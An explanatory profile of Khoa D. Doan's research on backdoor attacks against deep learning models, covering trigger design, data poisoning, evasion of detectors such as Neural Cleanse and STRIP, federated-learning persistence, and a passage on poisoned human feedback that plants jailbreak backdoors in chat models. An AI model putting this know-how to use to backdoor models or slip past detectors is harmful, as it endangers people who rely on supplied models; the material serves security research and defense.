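# Khoa D. Doan's research on backdoor attacks and defenses in deep learning

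## Who is Khoa D. Doan, and why does he treat backdoors as a security risk?

Khoa D. Doan is a computer scientist at VinUniversity in Hanoi, Vietnam, whose work includes the security of neural networks. Most of his security research concerns backdoors, which are behaviors hidden in a trained model that appear only when an input carries a secret signal. Since 2021, he and various co-authors have designed several backdoor attacks and a defense against them. He has also helped organize two workshops on backdoors and related topics.

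### How a backdoor works

A classifier that reads traffic signs from photographs can recognize stop signs and speed limits about as well as any other classifier of its type and still contain a backdoor. For example, whoever trained it could have made it label any sign with a small yellow square on it as "speed limit 80". The square is the trigger, and "speed limit 80" is the target class, the wrong label that the attacker wants. In *LIRA*, an early attack with triggers too faint to see, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) used four standard image collections, including GTSRB, which consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

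The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model trained on it acquires the hidden behavior. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, an attack that lets the attacker pick any target class at the moment of use, set out the standard recipe. The attacker takes M of the N training examples and runs each image x through a trigger function T, the rule that adds the trigger. The attacker also replaces the correct label y with a label η(y) of their own choosing. The share M/N is the poisoning rate. Training then proceeds in the ordinary way on altered and unaltered examples together, and if all goes well for the attacker, the resulting classifier f meets two conditions:

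- f(x) = y for an ordinary image
- f(T(x)) = η(y) for the same image with the trigger added

The network learns the second rule because the mark predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned examples, and a yellow square is an easier cue than the shape of a sign. In the simplest attack, called all-to-one, η assigns every triggered image the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the wrong label depends on the correct one and is often the next class in the list. With handwritten digits, a 3 is labeled 4 and a 9 is labeled 0.

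An attacker with enough access can also change the training algorithm or overwrite the model's parameters. In every case, the tampering happens before anyone uses the model. That separates backdoors from adversarial examples, where the attacker leaves the model alone and looks for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong output.

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of signs and the classifier labels 980 of them correctly: its clean accuracy is 98%. The attacker now adds the yellow square to the 950 photographs that do not already show an 80 limit, and 940 come out as "speed limit 80". That is an attack success rate of about 99%. (Photographs of the target class stay out of the count, since their label would be right anyway.)

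A buyer who tests the classifier on ordinary photographs sees only the 98%. No image in the test set carries the square, so the test never triggers the backdoor, and a clean model and a backdoored one can agree on every image. Most of the training data is usually still correct, so training pushes the model to do well on the kind of image the buyer will try. A suspicious buyer would have to guess the trigger. A square of 3 by 3 pixels can sit in 900 places in a 32 by 32 pixel image, and its colors can vary too. The triggers in LIRA and Marksman are faint noise that differs from image to image.

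### From advertising to security

Khoa D. Doan came to backdoor research fairly late, publishing his first papers on it in 2021, when he was at Baidu Research in the United States. His VinUniversity profile, *Khoa D. Doan, PhD*, lists a bachelor's degree from Webster University in 2006, a master's from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2015 and a PhD from Virginia Tech in 2021, all in computer science. During those years he also worked as a software engineer, and as a data scientist at NASA and at advertising companies such as Criteo. His papers from 2019 and 2020 are about finding advertising audiences and searching text quickly. He is now an assistant professor at VinUniversity and, according to his homepage, whose news runs to March 2026, associate director of the VinUni-Illinois Smart Health Center. Bao Gia Doan, who worked on a backdoor defense called Februus, is a different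 researcher.

### A supply-chain problem

A backdoor matters only if someone runs a model that an attacker has influenced. Over the years, Doan has given much the same explanation for how this happens. Models are expensive to build, so people get them, or parts of them, from others.

The emphasis shifts a little between papers, from the difficulty of building models to their value. In the introduction to LIRA, Doan and colleagues write that building models became so hard that customers began to outsource training or rent machine learning as a service, which created "security deficiencies in the supply chain". Marksman, a year later, describes trained models as "high-value assets" that attract attackers because they take computing power, labeled data and expertise to make. Value alone better explains why someone would steal a model than why someone would tamper with one, but Marksman connects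 it to backdoors through a weakness in "the model building supply chain".

The fullest version of this argument is in *Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Doan, 2023), a call for papers for a 2023 workshop. Doan sent it to a mailing list "on behalf of the Organizing Committee", so it is a joint statement by ten people rather than a personal one. The committee argued that because collecting data and training models is expensive, many individuals and companies use models or data from third parties. A malicious third party can put a backdoor into the model, or poison the data, before handing it over. The committee gave data and models equal weight, which the LIRA introduction does less plainly, and named a motive, "illegal benefits".

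Other backdoor researchers share Doan's reasoning. Much of this literature begins with BadNets, a 2017 attack whose paper already had the words "supply chain" in its subtitle. The two introductions and the call give no real case of a criminal planting a backdoor in a commercial model, and no estimate of how often it happens. It seems sound to argue that a dishonest supplier has an opportunity to cheat if customers cannot inspect what they receive, but this doesn't establish how many suppliers would want to.

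The traffic-sign example tends to hide a second gap, which is that after planting the backdoor, the attacker must still get a triggered input in front of the model. In Marksman, Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any input. This is reasonable for an online service that accepts image files, but much less so for a camera on a car, because noise that changes each pixel by a tiny amount is unlikely to survive being printed, lit and photographed. In the abstract of a paper on physical triggers, listed on his homepage, Doan and his co-authors concede that digital attacks remain limited in real-world systems and "vulnerable to disturbances in the physical world". They built an automated way to create image sets in which ordinary objects serve as triggers.

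### Three kinds of access

What an attacker can do depends on their place in the supply chain. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker and defender know and control. Doan's papers cover three quite different threat models.

A company that trains models for hire controls the data, the training procedure and the finished parameters, as does a stranger who uploads a ready-made model for others to download. LIRA and Marksman both assume an attacker with this full control. The attacker can train the trigger function and the classifier together, measure clean accuracy and attack success before delivery, and start again if either is too low. The victim may run known defenses on the finished model but can't see how it was trained.

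Someone who supplies only data is in a much weaker position, because they can alter some examples but may never see the resulting model. In the paper *Wicked Oddities*, Doan and his co-authors study an even more limited attacker, who provides images of only the target class and knows nothing about the victim's model or the other classes. The paper gives face recognition as an example, where a person might contribute photographs of just one face.

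In the remaining case, the attacker is one of many participants in federated learning, where devices or organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own data and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates. A malicious participant can send a poisoned update, but honest participants keep sending theirs, and in earlier attacks of this type the backdoor faded quickly once the attacker left.

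Results from one of these settings do not carry over to another. In the LIRA abstract, Doan and colleagues report attack success rates of 100% on several image collections, but the attacker controlled the entire training run. A company that trains its own model on downloaded images can conclude very little from those figures about its own exposure. The networks are also small. For color images, LIRA and Marksman both use versions of ResNet-18, which has roughly 11 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The measurements in these two papers therefore do not extend to models of every size, although the supply-chain argument does.

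### The 2023 workshop

The workshop "Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly" took place on 15 December 2023 in New Orleans, as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Doan is listed first among its ten organizers. Several of the others had written papers with him or later did, including Yingjie Lao of Clemson University, who worked on LIRA and Marksman, and Kok-Seng Wong, a colleague at VinUniversity. The organizers asked for short papers on attacks, defenses and what they called "backdoor for social good".

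The program reached well beyond image classifiers. NeurIPS's *Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2023), the workshop's website, lists seven invited talks. Three of them were about ownership and marking:

- Yiming Li spoke on backdoors as watermarks for dataset copyright.
- Jonas Geiping discussed the difference between safety and security in watermarking.
- Adam Dziedzic talked about stealing models and defending them against theft.

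Baoyuan Wu reviewed defenses and benchmarks, Bo Li discussed backdoors in large language models, and Ruoxi Jia gave a talk whose title the site doesn't list.

Florian Tramèr's "Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback" is probably the furthest in subject from traffic signs. Developers tune chat models on human judgments of which answers are better. An attacker who supplies some of those judgments can reward harmful answers whenever a secret word appears in the prompt. The tuned model then refuses dangerous requests as usual, unless the prompt contains that word. Like the sign classifier, the model behaves normally without the trigger, but here the trigger makes it give harmful answers in general rather than a single wrong label.

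Four of the five contributed talks also dealt with generative models (image generators and language models). Doan's own contribution was closer to his usual research. ML Anthology's publication index, *Doan, Khoa D*, lists a workshop paper on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters training inputs but keeps their correct labels. The paper was an early version of *Wicked Oddities*.

### Backdoors with good uses

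The "good" in the workshop's title refers to the call's claim that the same mechanism can serve honest purposes. The committee's main example is the watermark. Suppose a company sells a collection of images and wants to know whether a competitor has trained on it without paying. Before release, the company in effect poisons its own collection by adding a trigger to a small share of the images. Later it sends the competitor's model a hundred triggered images. A model that wasn't trained on the collection would not be expected to favor the target class, so if the model assigns that class to ninety of the hundred, the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

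A defender can also use a backdoor as a trap by planting one in their own model. An attacker who later searches for small changes to an input that fool the model tends to find the planted weakness first, because it is the easiest to find. The defender knows what activity this weakness produces inside the network and can flag inputs that produce it. Finally, the committee argues that studying backdoors improves our understanding of deep networks in general. One reason to believe this is that a researcher who plants a backdoor knows exactly what the hidden behavior is and when it should appear, which is rarely true of anything else a network has learned.

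Doan has done some work in this direction. His VinUniversity research profile, *Đoàn Đăng Khoa*, lists "Composite Concept Extraction Through Backdooring", which he wrote with Haripriya Harikumar, another of the workshop's organizers, and three others. The paper uses planted triggers to extract concepts that combine simpler ones.

His other example, SpARK, is a watermark for text written by language models, which he and his co-authors published in 2026. Earlier methods nudge the model's choice of words throughout a text so that a detector can recognize the pattern, but this can make the writing worse. SpARK marks only a small subset of the words. One variant ties the marks to words of certain grammatical types, and the other selects the places with a pseudorandom function. SpARK is a hidden signal with a beneficial use, but it is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because no special input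 has to activate it. Unlike most watermarks for generated text, watermarks for datasets and models often are backdoors. The committee also blurred this distinction when it cited "A Watermark for Large Language Models", a prize-winning paper from 2023, as a sign of interest in the topic.

### DIG-BUGS and the turn to training data

A second workshop, "Data in Generative Models: The Bad, the Ugly, and the Greats" (DIG-BUGS), followed on 19 July 2025 in Vancouver at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Doan (2025), in *Data in Generative Models*, again sent out the call on behalf of the committee, which now had eight members. They wanted to study the effect of data on AI "beyond backdoor attacks". Poisoning and backdoors remained on the list of topics, alongside several problems that need no attacker. One is memorization, where a model retains pieces of its training data and can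 reveal them. Another is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and inflate the model's scores.

The committee hypothesized that trustworthy generative models have to begin with well-managed training data. This claim is broader than the one about supply chains because it covers careless data collection as well as dishonest suppliers, and carelessness may well be the more common problem. The program of *DIG-BUGS* at ICML reflects this broader focus. None of the five contributed talks has backdoors in its title, although one poster was about backdoors in models that handle both images and text. Another poster dealt with unsafe add-ons for language models that users download from sharing platforms, where the earlier supply-chain concern also applies.

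### His views on AI risk more widely

Doan's public record is about the security of models and includes no position on AI alignment or governance. He has no known interview or talk on the dangers of AI in general. Some of his recent technical work touches on alignment in the narrow sense of training language models to follow human preferences. A 2025 paper of his deals with models that get worse when developers push such training too far. He also co-authored a poster at DIG-BUGS on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Both offer training methods rather than a view on where AI is heading. The talks he lists for 2025 were about novel problem solving with language models and about machine learning in low- and middle-income countries.

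## How did his early attacks make triggers hard to notice?

In 2021 and 2022, Khoa D. Doan, Yingjie Lao and Ping Li published three backdoor attacks from Baidu Research. In all three, the attacker trains the model and hands it to a customer. LIRA hides the trigger from people, and the Wasserstein backdoor also hides it from software that inspects the inside of the network. Marksman lets the attacker wait until the attack itself to choose which wrong label the model will give.

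### LIRA: learning the trigger and the classifier together

In most earlier attacks, the attacker chose a trigger by hand and then trained a classifier to respond to it. BadNets used a small patch of pixels. Later attacks blended a faint second picture into the image or added something like a reflection in glass, but people could still spot these. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) made the trigger harder to spot by warping the whole image very slightly, and it became the attack that researchers tried to outperform.

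LIRA, which Doan and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, replaces the hand-made trigger with a learned one. A network g takes an image x and produces noise for that particular image, which the trigger function adds:

T(x) = x + g(x), where g(x) changes no pixel by more than ε

Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

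The classifier f learns by minimizing a loss with two parts:

α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T(x)), η(y))

L measures how wrong a prediction is. The α part penalizes mistakes on clean images, and the β part penalizes triggered images that don't get the attacker's label η(y). Doan and colleagues weight them equally, at 0.5 each. The noise network trains on the triggered images alone. It learns to produce noise that this classifier responds to, while the classifier becomes more sensitive to that noise. This is why such faint noise can be enough. Partway through training, the attacker freezes the noise network and trains only the classifier, because clean accuracy otherwise tends to lag.

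In all-to-one attacks, LIRA succeeded 100% of the time on four image collections:

- MNIST (handwritten digits)
- CIFAR10 (small color photographs in ten classes)
- GTSRB (the German traffic signs)
- Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes)

Clean accuracy was about the same as for an ordinary classifier. WaNet already succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on the same datasets, so there was little room to improve the success rate. In all-to-all attacks, where the classifier should label each triggered image as the class after the right one, LIRA succeeded only 59% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. The classifier labels just 58% of clean images there correctly, and it can't reliably give the next class when it doesn't recognize the right one.

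The success rate also barely changed when Doan and colleagues varied ε between 0.001 and 0.1. On the same brightness scale, 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round away most or all of the trigger. The results at the smallest settings apply to an attacker who can feed raw numbers to the model, but probably not to one who has to upload an image file.

### The human test

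To test whether people could see the trigger, Doan and colleagues made a backdoored copy of each of 25 traffic-sign images. They asked 40 people, who had first learned how the attack works, to say which of the 50 images were genuine. That gave 2,000 answers for each attack.

| | Backdoored images that people judged genuine | Clean images that people judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 38.6% | 82.6% |
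| LIRA | 60.8% | 60.0% |

Of 1,000 answers about LIRA's backdoored images, 608 (60.8%) were "genuine", compared with 600 (60.0%) of 1,000 answers about clean images. The overall error rate was 50.4% (608 backdoored images missed and 400 false alarms), about what random guessing would produce. WaNet's error rate was lower, at 28%, partly because warping leaves round signs not quite round.

Doan and colleagues also claim that LIRA is the first work to learn both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier, but this looks too strong. In the Marksman paper a year later, they cite a 2020 attack by Nguyen and Tran among those that train a trigger generator while planting the backdoor. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses, that this earlier attack puts no special limit on the trigger, so it is often highly visible. LIRA's advance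 over it was therefore to keep a learned trigger too faint to see.

### Getting past the detectors

A customer can also run software on the model to look for backdoors. Doan and his co-authors tested all three attacks against the same well-known detectors, starting with Neural Cleanse. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. If the patch for "speed limit 80" needs only a few pixels while every other class needs a large one, that is suspicious, because a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to its target class. Neural Cleanse measures how far a class stands out with an anomaly index, and an index above 2 signals a backdoor.

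The LIRA paper states this threshold backwards, with an index below 2 as the warning sign. The later papers state it correctly, and LIRA's reported passes make sense only with the correct version. Neural Cleanse searches for large changes in a few pixels, whereas LIRA makes tiny changes all over the image, so these passes are less surprising than Doan and colleagues suggest. They call the passes impressive because they group LIRA with patch-based attacks.

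STRIP checks incoming images rather than the model. It alters each image, for example by overlaying other pictures, and checks whether the predicted label changes. Overlaying a truck on a stop sign should confuse a classifier. If the label stays "speed limit 80" whatever picture is overlaid, a trigger is probably causing it. This works against a trigger such as a yellow square, which survives the overlay. LIRA's noise is specific to each image, so the overlay tends to break the trigger, and the predictions vary about as much as they do for clean images.

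Spectral Signature examines latent representations, the numbers that a network computes for an image in its inner layers before it gives a label. Among images with the same predicted label, it finds the direction in which these numbers vary most, scores each image by how far it lies along that direction, and flags those with the highest scores. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues ran it on 5,000 clean and 500 backdoored images from each collection and found that the scores of the two groups overlapped completely. Their next paper showed that LIRA does still leave a mark inside the network.

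### The Wasserstein backdoor: hiding inside the network

A stop sign and its triggered copy can look identical, but the classifier has to label them differently, so their latent representations must diverge at some layer. The triggered copy's representation only needs to fall on the "speed limit 80" side of the decision boundary. LIRA's loss does not pull it toward the representations of real 80 signs, so triggered images can form a separate cluster.

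*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, which Doan, Lao and Li presented at NeurIPS 2021, shrinks the gap between the latent representations of clean and triggered images. They kept LIRA's formula for the trigger, with ε at 0.01, and added a penalty to the trigger function's loss. The penalty grows with the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match the other.

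The distance is easy to calculate for single numbers. Suppose three clean images land at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and three triggered images at 3, 4 and 5. Pairing them in sorted order matches 0 with 3, 1 with 4 and 2 with 5, so every gap is 3. The distance is the square root of the average squared gap, which is also 3. If the trigger function instead learns noise that puts the triggered images at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, the two groups overlap almost perfectly, and both the gaps and the distance fall to 0.1.

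Real latent representations are longer, with 512 numbers per image for MNIST and CIFAR10. The usual shortcut is to project them onto thousands of random lines and combine the distances. Doan and colleagues use one line per class, taken from the weights of the network's last layer. This requires much less computation, and it gave steadier estimates.

They also give a proof that the combined distance is zero only when the two sets are identical, but this can't be true in general. With ten classes there are ten lines, and two points in 512 dimensions can differ in a direction perpendicular to all ten. The penalty could therefore leave a difference between the sets that it doesn't measure.

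In the paper's supplement, Doan and colleagues report the distance between triggered images and clean ones with the same predicted label. As a baseline, they also report the distance between two random groups of clean images.

| | Clean images | WaNet | LIRA | Wasserstein backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.021 |
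| CIFAR10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.125 |

The penalty cut the distance to between a third and a fortieth of LIRA's, but the distance was still about three to five times the baseline. The attack remained almost as effective as LIRA, with an all-to-one success rate of 99% on all four collections, compared with LIRA's 100%.

Activation clustering, another detector, groups latent representations and checks whether one group consists of poisoned images. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the groups separate clean images from poisoned ones, with 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. BadNets scored between 0.979 and 0.998, so the detector caught it easily. The Wasserstein backdoor scored below 0.04 in three of four tests and 0.101 in the other. Adversarial Embedding, an older attack with the same aim, scored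 up to 0.642 and succeeded less often.

The new attack also passed Spectral Signature, but LIRA had done so despite leaving a much larger mark. *BackdoorBench* (2024), an earlier version of the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, describes both Spectral Signature and activation clustering as "quite ineffective" on every dataset. Passing these defenses is weak evidence that a backdoor is well hidden, and the measured distances are more informative.

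### Marksman: any target class on demand

With LIRA, the attacker fixes the wrong labels during training. A classifier that turns triggered stop signs into "speed limit 80" can't turn them into "yield" the next day. Marksman, which Doan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, removes this restriction by giving the noise network a second input, the class c that the attacker wants:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), and the classifier learns f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c

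The same photograph gets different noise for each target. The loss again combines clean and triggered images, with an extra term that favors noise spread across the whole picture. Marksman also uses stronger noise, with ε at 0.05, ten times LIRA's setting. In the LIRA supplement, Doan and colleagues recommended values below 0.01 for low-resolution images, so Marksman probably trades some invisibility for flexibility.

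A simpler way to get the same power is to plant a separate trigger for every class. Doan and colleagues built three such baselines, from patches, reflections and WaNet's warping. These are the success rates, averaged over all possible targets, at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| | Patches | Reflections | Warping | Marksman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8% | 34.1% | 78.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR10 | 48.7% | 73.0% | 30.8% | 100% |
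| GTSRB | 37.6% | 80.2% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 13.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% |

This comparison somewhat overstates Marksman's advantage, because an attacker who controls training can poison as much data as they like. With 50% of the data poisoned, the warping baseline succeeded 90.9% of the time on MNIST and 99.9% on the other three datasets. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while Marksman's fell by at most 0.7. For this kind of attacker, Marksman's main advantage over warping is a model that performs slightly better on ordinary images.

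Marksman also evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signature. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that these defenses were designed for attacks with a single target class. Neural Cleanse in particular depends on one class standing out from the rest, and in Marksman every class is a target.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that the trigger function works on networks it wasn't trained with. Doan and colleagues froze the function, used it to poison a training set, and trained new classifiers from scratch on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, some with the original network's design and some with a different one. The attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time in every combination, so an attacker might need to control only the training data. But the poisoned examples still carry wrong labels, so a person who checked them would see, for example, a stop sign labeled as something else.

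### LIRA in independent tests

Other researchers have used LIRA as a test case for years, including in work on removing backdoors, such as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). BackdoorBench includes both LIRA and Marksman among its 20 attacks. In its published analysis, Wu and colleagues draw general lessons instead of ranking LIRA. They found that Blended, a 2017 attack that mixes one fixed pattern into every image, still held up under most defenses. This finding is relevant to all three of Doan's attacks because it shows that a backdoor evidently doesn't need a sophisticated trigger to be hard to remove.

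LIRA had mixed results in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023). With no defense, it succeeded 91.5% of the time on CIFAR10, compared with 100% in the original paper. Two defenses reduced that to 10.3% and 6.7%, while another left it at 81.5%. The pattern was much the same on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) was the most direct challenge. Its detector needs only a few clean images and the ability to run the model. It starts with a random trigger, changes it a little at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that push more images toward one class. If it finds a trigger that works on nearly every image, the model probably has a backdoor. For LIRA, Popovic's team searched for one faint noise pattern to use on every image.

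Popovic and colleagues found that this works even though LIRA's noise differs from image to image, because models with such backdoors also learn to respond to fixed triggers as a by-product of training. On CIFAR10, the best pattern scored an average of 75.0 out of 100 for models with an all-to-one LIRA backdoor and 15.8 for clean models. The detector separated LIRA models from clean ones perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR10 and GTSRB, for both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, and did equally well against WaNet.

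A defender would still have to choose the threshold carefully. The team's standard threshold is 95, and many of the CIFAR10 models with LIRA backdoors would fall below it. The team also knew that LIRA's noise is faint and narrowed the search accordingly. An attacker can respond by accepting a lower attack success rate. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), LIRA models with a lower rate produced a much flatter signal, in which the target class no longer stood out clearly.

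## What can an attacker do without controlling training?

A company that trains its own models doesn't face the kind of attacker LIRA and Marksman assume, but it usually still gets some of its data from other people. A supplier can alter that data but can't check whether the backdoor worked, or try again if it didn't. Most of the attacks Khoa D. Doan has worked on since 2023 assume an attacker in roughly this position.

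A person checking the data may notice wrong labels, as with Marksman's poisoned training sets, so using them is a risk for this attacker. A clean-label attack avoids this risk by keeping the correct labels.

### Clean-label poisoning and odd examples

Keeping the labels correct makes poisoning much harder. Suppose the attacker wants triggered images to be classified as "airplane". In ordinary poisoning, they put the trigger on a picture of a frog and label it "airplane". Nothing else in the picture suggests an airplane, so the network has to rely on the trigger to predict that label. In a clean-label attack, they put the trigger on pictures of airplanes. Wings and sky already predict the label, so the network can do well while largely ignoring the trigger.

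*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which Doan co-wrote and which appeared at ICLR in 2025, puts the trigger on the airplanes that look least like the others. An airplane photographed from a strange angle may lack the usual cues, which makes the trigger useful to the network again. To check this, the researchers ranked the images in one class by how hard a trained classifier found them, then poisoned groups of increasing difficulty. The attack succeeded more often when the poisoned images were harder.

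The attacker in the paper can't make that ranking, because it requires images of every class and they have images of only one. But they can download a network already trained on general photographs and use it to turn each of their images into a latent representation. They then score each image by its average distance from its nearest neighbors, and the images with the highest scores are the most unusual. The score correlates only moderately with real difficulty (0.50 for CIFAR10's airplanes), but that is enough for the attack to work.

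Nguyen and colleagues tried three existing triggers on a ResNet-18. The table shows success rates when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class, which is 500 images in CIFAR10 (1% of the training data) and 150 images in the GTSRB traffic sign dataset (0.38%).

| Trigger | CIFAR10, random images | CIFAR10, odd images | GTSRB, random images | GTSRB, odd images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
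| Faint second picture | 37.6% | 52.9% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| Wave pattern | 60.5% | 80.6% | 48.1% | 57.1% |

On CIFAR10, poisoning 250 unusual images worked about as well as poisoning 1,000 random ones. The three triggers succeeded 86%, 45% and 76% of the time with the unusual images, and 78%, 44% and 78% with the random ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

Choosing odd images also improved Narcissus, an attack by other researchers that optimizes the trigger itself. With 25 of 50,000 images poisoned, Narcissus succeeded 13% of the time with typical images, 56% with random ones and 90% with odd ones. This is good evidence that the choice of images matters, not just their number.

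The attack worked much less well on traffic signs, probably because the downloaded network had learned from everyday photographs and was worse at identifying unusual speed-limit signs. Results were also modest for face recognition, one of the paper's examples of where the threat might arise. The target was an actress with 322 training photographs. With a fifth of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 13% when the photographs were chosen at random. With half of them poisoned, about 160 photographs, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 29% for random selection. These results make the threat from a malicious contributor look less alarming than the CIFAR10 results suggest.

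Clean-label attacks can still use visible triggers. The labels are correct, but one trigger is a checkerboard patch and another is a Hello Kitty picture blended into the image at 20% strength. Nguyen and colleagues argue that so few poisoned images are very hard to spot, which is plausible if someone samples the data at random. But the attack concentrates on outliers, which a curator could find with the same downloaded network and inspect first.

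### Triggers that pass for ordinary events

The trigger also has to reach the model when someone is using it. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), another of Doan's collaborations, uses a trigger that anyone can produce by saving an image as a JPEG. JPEG shrinks files by discarding detail that people barely notice, which leaves small errors all over the picture. The attacker compresses some training images and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

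With 5% of the training data compressed and relabeled, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on all four datasets Yang and colleagues tried. It also worked with correct labels. Compressing 10% of one CIFAR10 class gave a success rate near 100%, but only at a quality setting of 30, compared with their software's default equivalent of 75. For traffic signs, the attacker had to compress half of the class at a quality of 20, or the whole class at a milder setting. Yang and colleagues describe the changes as unnoticeable but didn't test this on people, which Doan and his co-authors had done for LIRA.

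The bigger difficulty is that people compress images all the time. A classifier with this backdoor would give the target label to pictures that innocent users had saved as JPEGs, and somebody would eventually notice. Switching formats doesn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues used WebP, a newer format, as the trigger on CIFAR10, the model also gave the target label to 92% of images compressed as JPEGs. They present this as an extra option for the attacker, but it also means the attacker can't control what sets off the backdoor.

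For a model that sees through a camera, physical objects such as sunglasses are more practical triggers. Researchers have studied them less, partly because the photographs are so laborious to collect. Poisoning 5% of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, would take 65,000 photographs with the object in them. Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, automated the work in three steps:

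- A model that answers questions about images suggests objects that would fit the scene.
- An image generator adds the object to existing pictures or makes new ones.
- A scoring model keeps the most natural results.

Accidental activation affects the choice of object here too. Yang and colleagues prefer objects that the first model suggests for between 10% and half of the images, such as a book in an indoor scene. Objects suggested for more images would set off the backdoor too often, and objects suggested for fewer would look out of place if they kept turning up. According to their abstract, models trained on the synthetic images also responded to real objects.

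Anyone who inspects the data can still see the trigger in these pictures. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that keeps the trigger object out of the training set. The attacker adds faint noise to about 30 correctly labeled photographs of, say, a company's chief executive. When an employee later puts on a certain pair of sunglasses, the system identifies them as the chief executive.

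The noise works because of what it does to training. Mislabeled photographs of the employee in sunglasses would push the network's parameters in a particular direction. The attacker adjusts the noise until the executive's photographs push in nearly the same direction. Dao and colleagues borrowed this from dataset distillation, a technique for squeezing the effect of a large training set into a few examples. The table compares the best version of their attack with two cruder ones that use wrong labels, when the victim retrains the whole network:

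| Trigger | Altered images in the new attack | Pasted picture of the object, wrong labels | Real photographs of the object, wrong labels | Faint noise, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 30 | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The low figures for pasted pictures support the argument that digital triggers translate poorly to the physical world. A network that has memorized one fixed image of a phone doesn't react to a real phone held at an angle. Faint noise did as well as mislabeled photographs, which is surprising, since the training data never shows the object openly. (Magnified many times, some of the noise does have the shape of sunglasses.)

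The success rates are probably somewhat inflated, however, because Dao and colleagues tested on all of the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to craft the noise. This attacker also knows far more than the one in *Wicked Oddities*, with access to the training data and knowledge of the design of the victim's network. Knowing the design turned out to be essential. Noise crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded 81.5% of the time against another ResNet-18 but less than 1% of the time against three other designs.

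Crafting the noise on all four designs together raised the success rate to between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. Dao and colleagues conclude that such noise generalizes across designs, but they tested it only on the four designs used to craft it, so their test can't show whether it works on others. In an earlier version of this work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) also named accidental activation of the backdoor by unintended objects or people as a key limitation.

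### One participant among many

In federated learning, the attacker takes part in training but controls only part of it. In the simplest scheme, the server averages the changes that a few participants send in each round and adds the result, usually scaled down, to the shared model. If one of ten participants is malicious, its change counts for a tenth of the average, and once it leaves, the honest participants' changes tend to erase the backdoor.

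Doan and four co-authors presented IBA ("irreversible backdoor attack") at NeurIPS in 2023 as an attempt to prevent this. As in LIRA, the attacker learns a faint trigger instead of designing one by hand. The malicious participants then concentrate their changes on parameters that honest training rarely alters, so that the backdoor lasts longer. Doan, three of those co-authors and two others also wrote a survey of backdoors in federated learning, listed under 2024 on dblp's bibliography page *Khoa D. Doan*.

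*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared IBA with other attacks under the same conditions. Doan and Kok-Seng Wong worked on both IBA and the benchmark, so the test isn't independent, but it is fairly tough. The CIFAR10 experiment simulated 100 participants, ten of them controlled by the attacker. Ten of the 100 took part in each round. The attack ran for 300 rounds, and honest training then continued for another 300.

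IBA reached a success rate of 100%, compared with 58% for a fixed patch, and stayed above 50% in nearly all later rounds. Dao and colleagues tried seven more robust ways of combining the changes, and only one lowered IBA's success rate, to 61%. Six methods for detecting malicious participants made no difference.

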